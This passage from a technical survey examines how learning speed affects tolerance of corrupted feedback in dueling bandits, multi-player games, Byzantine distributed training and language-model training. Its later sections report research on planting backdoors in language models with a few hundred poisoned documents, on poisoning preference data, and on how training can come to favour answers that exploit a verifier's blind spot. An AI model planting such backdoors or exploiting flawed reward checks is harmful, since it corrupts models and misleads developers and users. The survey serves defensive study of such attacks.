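The errors in this case shrink at the same rate as RoSMID's test distance. For ρ = 0.5, the test distance is about T^(1/4)/√t and the error is at most about 1/√t. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the test distance is always about 32 times the maximum error, so the errors are never big enough to hide a steep slope.

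False answers can still hide a gentle slope near the best action, but a wrong step does less harm there. Any upper bound on the regret implies that the learner is usually close to the best action, so false answers do less harm than first assumed. This gives a smaller upper bound, and the proof repeats the argument with each new bound. For ρ = 0.5, the exponent of T falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.625 and approaches 0.5.

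Corruption is harder to tolerate when the adversary can time it freely. For a total corruption of 1,000 over a million rounds, the bound in Proposition 2 is about 31,600 at a = 0.5. Choosing a = 2/3 lowers the bound to about 10,000, but making that choice requires knowing the total. Cheng and colleagues would like an algorithm whose regret is of order √T + C against arbitrary corruption. Their own lemma implies that such an algorithm would need C as an input. Without it, an algorithm with regret of √T on uncorrupted feedback could suffer linear regret at a corruption budget of order T^0.75.

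Once total corruption exceeds order √T, it increases regret even if it fades over time and the learner knows ρ. Suppose the best action θ is either 0.18 or −0.18, the learner can choose any action x between them, and its utility is θx − x²/2. The adversary cancels the term θx, which never exceeds about 0.03, so the learner cannot determine the sign of θ and loses at least 0.016 per round on average. Over a million rounds, a total corruption of at most 32,000, which corresponds to ρ = 0.75, causes a regret of about 16,000. RoSMID lowers its learning rate to order T^(−ρ) in such cases, so on some problems its regret is of order T^ρ even if all the answers are honest.

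### Simulated users

Cheng and colleagues simulated five-dimensional actions over 100,000 rounds, with five runs per setting and errors that faded over time. The results matched the theory. At a = 0.9, RoSMID's regret grew more slowly than linearly even for ρ = 0.95. At a = 0.8, regret grew more slowly than at a = 0.9 for ρ = 0.5, but became linear for ρ = 0.95, which is above the predicted limit of 0.9. Dueling bandit gradient descent showed the same pattern at b = 0.05 and b = 0.1.

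In another comparison, with ρ between 0.5 and 0.75, RoSMID with a = 0.5 did best. Sparring, a heuristic that lets two bandit algorithms compete but has no guarantee, came close.

However, the evidence for sublinear regret is fairly weak. Cheng and colleagues plotted regret against time on logarithmic scales and measured the slope over the last 1,000 rounds. This slope is below 1 whenever the current loss per round is below its average so far, so a learner stuck at a wrong action would also have a slope below 1 if it had done even worse at the start. Fading errors are also easier to tolerate than corruption that an adversary times to do the most damage.

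### Moving an equilibrium by deceiving one player

In a game, each player's payoff also depends on what the others do, and the others may be learning too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Yao and colleagues asked how much false feedback an attacker needs to make a group of learners settle away from the equilibrium, if the attacker can alter the payoffs seen by only one of them.

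Their main example is Cournot competition, in which several firms decide how much of the same product to make, and the price falls as total output rises. In their experiments, the price is 10 minus 0.05 times total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. With ten firms, each makes 16.4 units at equilibrium and earns a profit of 13.4.

Suppose an attacker wants firm 1 to make 10 units more than its best reply to the other firms. Let x be firm 1's output and z the output the attacker wants. After each round, he changes the profit that firm 1 observes by

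c = x − z.

At z, each extra unit of output lowers firm 1's true profit by about 1 and raises the false term by 1. These changes cancel, so z looks like the most profitable output.

The other firms see their true profits, but they produce less in response to firm 1's higher output. By the formulas for this game, firm 1 ends up producing 34.5 units and each of the others 14.5. Total profit falls from 134 to 120. Firm 1's true profit rises to 25.1 because its rivals produce less, so the false data hurts the other firms rather than firm 1.

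Once firm 1 produces z, the formula gives c = 0, so the attacker doesn't have to falsify anything while play stays at the new equilibrium. He has to act only when firm 1 produces something else, so he falsifies less per round as the players converge. If their distance from the equilibrium shrinks like t^(−a), the total falsification over T rounds is of order T^(1−a), so diverting players who converge faster takes less falsification.

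Yao and colleagues prove a general version for strongly monotone games, where each player's payoff is concave in their own action and a condition on all the payoffs together guarantees a single equilibrium. The attack preserves this structure if the shift is small enough, so algorithms that would have converged to the true equilibrium converge to the false one. If the root-mean-square distance to the equilibrium shrinks like t^(−a), a budget of order T^(1−2a/3) is enough for the attack.

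How far the attack can move the players depends on the game. In Cournot competition, it can shift the equilibrium by any amount, and in any direction if the attacker can deceive every firm. In a Tullock contest, where players spend effort to win a prize, the largest possible shift gets smaller as more players join.

### How much tolerance a slower rate buys

Yao and colleagues also analyzed a defence. MD-SCB, an algorithm by Wenjia Ba and colleagues, converges at a = 0.25, the fastest possible rate when players see only their own payoffs. The defence makes its learning rate shrink faster over time, which lowers a. At any such setting, the players still converge to the true equilibrium if the budget grows more slowly than T^(1−a), though convergence may be slower.

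Corollary 1 combines the attack and the defence to bound the critical budget. For the most tolerant algorithm with rate a, the budget's exponent is between 1 − a and 1 − 2a/3. The table applies these bounds to a million rounds, ignoring constants.

| Rate a | Steps to cut the error to a tenth | MD-SCB converges below | Attack succeeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10,000 | T^0.75 = 31,600 | T^0.83 = 100,000 |
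| 0.15 | 4.6 million | T^0.85 = 126,000 | T^0.90 = 251,000 |
| 0.05 | 10^20 | T^0.95 = 501,000 | T^0.97 = 631,000 |

The last row matters only in theory, since no one can wait 10^20 steps. Even a moderate defence greatly increases the error. If the players expect a corruption budget of order T^0.8, the best setting in the analysis gives a typical error of about 0.4 after a million rounds, on a scale where the undefended algorithm would have an error of 0.03 on clean data.

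These bounds don't show that every reduction in speed increases tolerance. At a = 0.25, the attack provably works from T^0.83. At a = 0.2, MD-SCB is provably safe only up to T^0.80, so the slower setting might be no more tolerant. A slower rate is provably more tolerant only when it is below two thirds of the faster one, which here means below about 0.167.

Most of this gap seems to come from how the proof bounds the attack's total corruption. The proof divides outcomes into likely ones, where play is close to the false equilibrium, and unlikely ones, for which it assumes the largest possible corruption. A shorter argument works for Cournot competition. The corruption in each round is at most proportional to the distance between play and the false equilibrium, and the average distance is never more than the root-mean-square distance. The average corruption in round t is therefore at most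 of order t^(−a), and the total over T rounds is at most of order T^(1−a), which matches the limit up to which MD-SCB is safe. The published proof also bounds the corruption by a multiple of this distance in other games, so the same argument should work there. The critical exponent would then be exactly 1 − a, and any reduction in MD-SCB's rate would raise its tolerance.

An exponent of 1 − a would also match the ceiling for human comparisons. If the distance from equilibrium shrinks like t^(−a), the squared distances add up to order R = T^(1−2a), so √(RT) is T^(1−a). The mechanism is also the same. Players who use MD-SCB keep testing actions at a distance of about t^(−a) from their current choice, and these tests limit how fast they converge.

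Slowing the players takes much less corruption than diverting them permanently. With a = 0.25, MD-SCB converges at the same rate as it would without corruption as long as the budget stays below order T^0.25, or about 32 over a million rounds. An attacker can slow the players with a budget of order T^0.42, or about 316, by diverting them for a while and then stopping.

### An algorithm without the trade-off

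The other algorithm that Yao and colleagues studied, an older method called MAMD, doesn't have this trade-off in its guarantees. Its rate a can be set between about 0.125 and 0.167, and its guaranteed tolerance is of order T^(4a), so the fastest setting also has the highest guaranteed tolerance, T^0.67 compared with T^0.5 for the slowest. Yao and colleagues say in the main text that MAMD shows a similar trade-off to MD-SCB, but they acknowledge in the appendix that the theory gives no trade-off for attacks that move the equilibrium.

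At full speed, MD-SCB converges faster than MAMD and has a higher guaranteed tolerance, T^0.75. This is evidence against reading (c) but doesn't disprove it, because MAMD may tolerate more corruption than its guarantee covers. At either setting, the known attack requires more corruption than the guarantee covers.

### The attack in simulation

Yao and colleagues ran the attack on MD-SCB in Cournot games with 10, 50 and 100 firms. They used three learning-rate schedules, with a = 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, and repeated each simulation 20 times. The attack led firm 1 to produce less than its best reply. Play moved away from the true equilibrium, and the total corruption grew more slowly than the number of rounds. With ten firms, the attack needed the least corruption against the fastest schedule. The same ranking appeared for MAMD, even though its guarantees imply the opposite.

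The shift was smaller in larger games, partly because each firm has much less output to lose. At equilibrium, a firm makes 16.4 units when there are 10 firms and 1.8 when there are 100.

The simulations measured the cost of the attack with no limit on the attacker's budget. A more direct test of reading (a) would have been to attack fast and slow players with the same limited budget and check which of them resisted. The runs also lasted fewer than 20,000 rounds, in which a player with a = 0.05 barely approaches any equilibrium. Some of the extra cost of attacking slow players may therefore come from how long they take to move away from the starting point.

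### What the attacker must know

The attacker needs to know the payoff function of the player he deceives, but not those of the others, and must see everyone's actions. In the Cournot example, he needs the price formula and firm 1's costs to work out z. If he overestimates z by 0.5, firm 1 still settles at the same output, because adding a constant to all its profits doesn't change which output looks best. But the attacker changes its observed profit by 0.5 in every round, which adds up to 500,000 over a million rounds. To keep this total sublinear, he would have to correct his estimate as he goes. Yao and colleagues suggest that future attackers could learn the payoff function by watching the players. They also point out that a well-meaning planner could use the same method to steer players towards a better outcome by giving incentives to only one of them.

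They list three open problems:

1. What is the cheapest attack that works against every algorithm with a given rate?
2. Does an attacker gain anything by seeing the algorithm before designing the attack?
3. Which algorithm with a given rate tolerates the most corruption?

If the shorter calculation of how much corruption the attack needs holds in general, the attack on one player and MD-SCB already have the best possible exponent, and seeing the algorithm first doesn't change it. Constant factors would remain open, including how they depend on the number of players. Cheng's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Aligning AI System with Human Preference*, includes both studies as chapters and adds a section on guarantees of attack success to the games chapter. It still calls the trade-off "intrinsic".

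## Training large models: faulty workers, false labels and noisy rewards

Neural networks also learn by gradient descent, but most of the guarantees above assume a simpler problem, such as a convex loss or a short list of actions. Researchers therefore need experiments as well as proofs to find out whether faster training makes a network more vulnerable to corrupted feedback. The theory is most developed for distributed training, where some of the machines may send false gradients.

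### Combining gradients from many machines

Developers of large networks divide training among many machines, called workers. In each round, every worker computes a gradient from its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the gradients and updates the network. A worker may send a false gradient because its hardware fails or an attacker controls it. Researchers call such workers "Byzantine".

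Suppose five workers each send a gradient for a network with two parameters, and the fifth worker is faulty.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Worker 2 | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| Worker 3 | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| Worker 4 | 1.1 | −2.3 |
| Worker 5 (faulty) | −50 | 40 |
| Mean of all five | −9.16 | 6.36 |
| Median of each column | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The honest workers average 1.05 and −2.05. The mean of all five has the wrong sign for both parameters, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that a single faulty machine can skew the mean by any amount. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each column, stays close to the honest average. Rules like this one that replace the mean are called robust aggregators.

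The median is merely less efficient than the mean when the noise is normal, but when the noise is skewed it can converge to the wrong value, however many workers there are. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of a distribution with a long upper tail, a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26.

They also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with 16 honest workers and data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Aggregators based on the median reached only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits. Gradients from the rarer digits looked like outliers, so the aggregators ignored them.

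### What robustness costs when every worker is honest

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They studied aggregators that tolerate up to f̂ faulty workers out of n. Such an aggregator guarantees that

squared error ≤ κ × spread,

where the error is the distance from the honest workers' average gradient, and the spread is the mean squared distance of their gradients from that average. A smaller κ means a more accurate aggregator. According to Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, the analysis by Yang and colleagues gives a lower limit of f̂/(n − f̂) for κ when no worker is faulty.

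To see why, suppose an aggregator tolerates five faulty workers out of 25, and that 20 workers send 0 and five send 1. The five might be faulty. If they are, the honest workers agree exactly, so the spread is zero and the guarantee allows no error. The aggregator therefore has to return 0. But if all 25 workers are honest, the correct average is 0.2. The squared error is 0.04 and the spread is 0.16, so κ is at least 0.25.

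Chen and colleagues extended the limit to cases with f faulty workers, where it becomes f̂/(n − f − f̂). The table shows this limit for 25 workers.

| Faulty workers tolerated, f̂ | Lowest κ, none faulty | Lowest κ, five faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | no guarantee |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

If more workers are faulty than the aggregator tolerates, the error can be arbitrarily large, so it is safer to overestimate the number of faulty workers, even though this raises κ. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) also finds that overestimating this number increases the error for two other aggregators.

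Yang and colleagues prove similar limits for the convergence of gradient descent. However, trimming gradients can reduce accuracy without changing speed. Suppose each of the 25 workers computes a gradient that moves a single parameter x toward a target, which is 1 for five workers and 0 for the rest. With the mean of the gradients, gradient descent converges to 0.2, the best compromise. With a trimmed mean that drops the five highest and five lowest gradients, it converges to 0. In both cases, the distance to the final value shrinks by the same factor at each step.

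The loss from robust aggregation also depends on how much the workers differ. If they all draw on the same data and use large batches, their gradients are nearly identical and the loss is small.

Robust aggregation can do more harm than the fault it guards against. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers workers who compute their gradients correctly but from false labels, which limits how extreme the gradients can be. If the workers' data differ enough, the plain mean has a lower error in theory than the leading robust aggregators. In the example above, suppose false labels change one worker's target from 0 to −1. The mean then settles at 0.16 and the trimmed mean still settles at 0, while the correct value for the 24 honest workers is 0.21. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) also concludes that arbitrary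 false gradients hurt performance on new data more than poisoned training data does.

### Reducing the noise among honest workers

A faulty worker can send gradients that stay within the normal scatter of honest ones but always err in the same direction. No aggregator can reliably detect this in a single round, and the small errors add up. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any method that doesn't track individual workers from round to round is left with an error of at least order δσ²/μ on some problems, where δ is the share of faulty workers, σ² is the variance of the honest noise and μ is the curvature of the loss.

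Their remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients:

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁.

This is called worker momentum. It is the smoothing rule from the section on step size, with h = 1 − β, so it reduces random noise but not a constant bias. Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 and a faulty worker's gradients are always too low by 1. An error of that size is ordinary in a single round. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation of an honest worker's average falls to 0.23, so the faulty worker's average is eventually more than four standard deviations too low. With β = 0.99, the gap eventually reaches 14 standard deviations.

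The server then combines these averages with a robust aggregator. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centered clipping, which starts from the previous round's result and limits how far each worker can pull it, much as Huber's cap limits the pull of an outlier. After T rounds, the average squared gradient is at most of order

σ√[(1/n + δ)/T].

With no faulty workers, this rate is the best possible for ordinary noisy gradient descent, so adding protection doesn't worsen the exponent. Ignoring constants, training with 25 workers, one of them faulty, takes about twice as many rounds to reach a given accuracy as training with none faulty. With 1,000 workers and the same faulty share (δ = 4%), it takes about 41 times as many, because adding workers reduces the 1/n term but not δ. The constants are large, and the proof for centered clipping covers faulty shares of up to 10%.

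Under the theory, the learning rate should also be lower and the momentum higher when a larger share of workers is faulty. A server that prepares for 4% of its 1,000 workers to be faulty would cut its learning rate by a factor of about six, and the guarantee would then require about 41 times as many rounds, even if every worker were honest. This recommendation is based on an upper bound on the error rather than an attack that succeeds at the faster setting, so it appears to fit reading (a) but doesn't establish it.

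Karimireddy and colleagues tested worker momentum on an image-recognition network with 25 workers, 5 of them faulty (11 in one type of attack). They varied the amount of momentum but kept the same learning-rate schedule. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate, whichever aggregator they used. With centered clipping, the results under the two attacks that hide in the noise were very close to those without an attack.

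This defence relies on the same workers being faulty throughout. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) points out that when a faulty worker becomes honest, its past misbehaviour can still affect what it sends. With β = 0.99, a false gradient takes about 230 rounds to lose 90% of its weight.

Other ways of reducing noise improve the convergence rate itself. In *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022), each worker occasionally computes an exact gradient over all its data, and in the other rounds estimates only how its gradient has changed since the last step. Steps get smaller as training converges, so these changes and the noise in them shrink too, which makes it harder for faulty workers to pass off false gradients as noise.

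The table compares this method with two from Karimireddy and colleagues, using the rates that Gorbunov and colleagues list for workers with identical data. The comparison applies once the gradient is small.

| Method | Increase in rounds when the target gradient is ten times smaller |
|---|---|
| Worker momentum | 10,000 times |
| Momentum with variance reduction | 1,000 times |
| Occasional exact gradients | 100 times |

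All three methods can use the same type of robust aggregator, which determines the share of faulty workers they can withstand. The faster methods therefore have the same guaranteed tolerance as the slowest, contrary to reading (c), but they need extra assumptions, such as a data set small enough that computing an exact gradient occasionally is practical.

If the workers' data differ, the comparison is less favourable to the faster method. Every method then has an error that more training can't remove, because a faulty worker may look like an honest one with unusual data. Measured by the squared gradient, the guaranteed limit on this error is up to m/b times as high for the method with exact gradients as for worker momentum, where m is the number of examples per worker and b is the number used in an ordinary round. With 3,200 examples and batches of 32, m/b is 100. Using exact gradients more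 often lowers the limit but takes more computation. The factor may come from the proof rather than the method, since the known lower bound for all methods doesn't contain it.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested their method mainly on logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. Four honest workers and one faulty worker all had access to the full data set. Theirs was the only method in the comparison whose error kept shrinking by a constant factor per round. Compressing the workers' messages adds noise. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues note in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* that compression can severely weaken a robust aggregator, and that variance reduction counteracts this.

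### Poisoned documents in language-model training

Language models learn from text collected from the public web, where anyone can publish false documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many such documents it takes to plant a backdoor, in this case a phrase that made the model produce gibberish. Without the phrase, the model behaved normally.

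The experiments covered 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training data was 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

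If a model simply averaged its data, 20 times as much clean text would make the same poison 20 times weaker. Souly and colleagues note that larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. That explanation would suggest that faster learners are easier to poison, but they did not test this directly. They varied model size and the amount of clean data, and learning speed is only correlated with model size.

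Differences in model size may not be needed to explain the result. Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on twice the standard amount of data, and the attack was about equally effective each time. Clean text therefore seems to dilute the poison very little, even at a fixed model size. A likely reason is that the trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so clean text contains no evidence about what should follow it, just as a bandit learner gets no evidence about an action it never tries. The required number of poisoned documents may still vary somewhat with model size, since the experiment only shows that it is between 100 and 250.

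A smaller test comes closer to varying the learning rate. Souly and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter model at three stages of its original training and continued training it on poisoned batches to plant a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Four poisoned batches were enough at every stage when they used the same low learning rate throughout. The attack took roughly the same number with the original learning rates, which were higher at earlier stages, although the results at the earliest stage were noisier. So a higher learning rate did not noticeably reduce the number of poisoned batches needed. This was a side experiment with three runs per setting, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

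The number of updates on poisoned data may matter more. When each batch contained a larger share of poisoned samples, the attack required more of them to work. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that packing the samples into fewer batches results in fewer such updates.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also tried other learning rates and still concluded that the number of poisoned examples was the main factor.

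Backdoors faded slowly when training continued on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors from pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning in their test, but they cite work in which backdoors planted in larger models did survive.

### False preference labels

Developers also train language models on people's choices between two answers. One approach fits a reward model to these choices and then trains the language model to score well on it, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model to the choices directly, without a separate reward model.

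Both approaches usually rely on the logistic model of comparisons from the previous section, with the quality r of an answer in place of utility. If random errors reverse a share ε of the labels, a true preference probability P appears as

ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

With 10% of the labels reversed, a 90% preference appears as an 82% preference. The apparent difference in quality between the two answers falls from 2.2 to 1.5. The better answer still looks better as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed.

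In their standard forms, PPO and DPO have the same ideal solution. It multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the same false labels therefore lead both methods to the same wrong solution, however fast either one learns. In the example, with λ = 1, training should multiply the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's by 9, but the false labels reduce this factor to 4.6.

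PPO and DPO may react differently to false labels when data is limited. PPO generates new answers during training. If these are unlike the answers people compared, the reward model may score them too highly, and PPO can then reinforce them. DPO, in its usual form, learns only from the answers in the data set, but each false label affects the language model directly. A fair test would train both on the same false labels at several learning rates.

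Souly and colleagues describe earlier attacks that worked on both kinds of training. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the data for a reward model, and the benchmark PoisonBench covers several preference methods, including DPO. But Souly and colleagues point out that none of this work studied how an attack's success depends on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The results are therefore weak evidence about which method tolerates more corruption, and they don't show how learning speed affects that tolerance.

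### Rewards from an imperfect checker

For mathematics and programming tasks, a program called a verifier can check an answer and give a reward of 1 or 0, but verifiers make mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether these mistakes only slow training or also change its final result, and whether a critical threshold separates the two cases.

A simple model gives an answer for random mistakes. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a right one with probability ρ₁. If the language model answers correctly with probability p, its average reward is

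ρ₀ + Jp, where J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁.

Basic policy-gradient training changes the model in the direction that raises the average reward. Each step raises the log-odds of a correct answer by an average of αJp(1 − p), where α is the learning rate, p is the probability of a correct answer, and J is the factor by which the verifier's mistakes scale the average step. As long as J is positive, p still approaches 1, but it takes 1/J times as many steps as with a perfect verifier. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below that it learns to give wrong answers. Under this rule, the threshold is therefore J = 0 at any learning rate.

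*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2. It used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. These noise rates give J = 0.7, so the simple model predicts that training takes about 43% more steps. The study also tested two corrections for the noise. The first replaces each reward R with (R − ρ₀)/J, which in the simple model has the same average effect as raising the learning rate by 43%. The second requires knowing only ρ₁. On average over six benchmarks, both corrections improved on uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards. The study kept the other training settings the same, so it doesn't show how learning speed affects tolerance of noise.

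*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested more noise levels, up to 50%. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, averaged over two late evaluations.

| Noise rate | Score compared with the clean baseline of 0.890 |
|---|---|
| 5–20% | within 1 point |
| 25% | 1.4 points lower |
| 30% | 2.0 points lower |

These results don't establish that 20% noise is safe. At that level, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points lower to 1.8 points higher, so the true drop could be larger than the one measured at 30%. The comparison also uses the same number of training steps for every noise level, so a lower score could mean either that the model was learning more slowly and would have caught up, or that it was converging to a worse result. The experiment varied the noise but did not test whether faster training tolerates less of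 it.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and rejects nearly all wrong ones, except for one kind of flawed answer that it accepts 95% of the time. If the model gives this kind of answer only 1% of the time at first, the verifier's overall error rate looks low. But the flawed answer has the highest average reward, so with enough training the simple policy-gradient model will give it more often than the right one, and a lower learning rate would only delay this.
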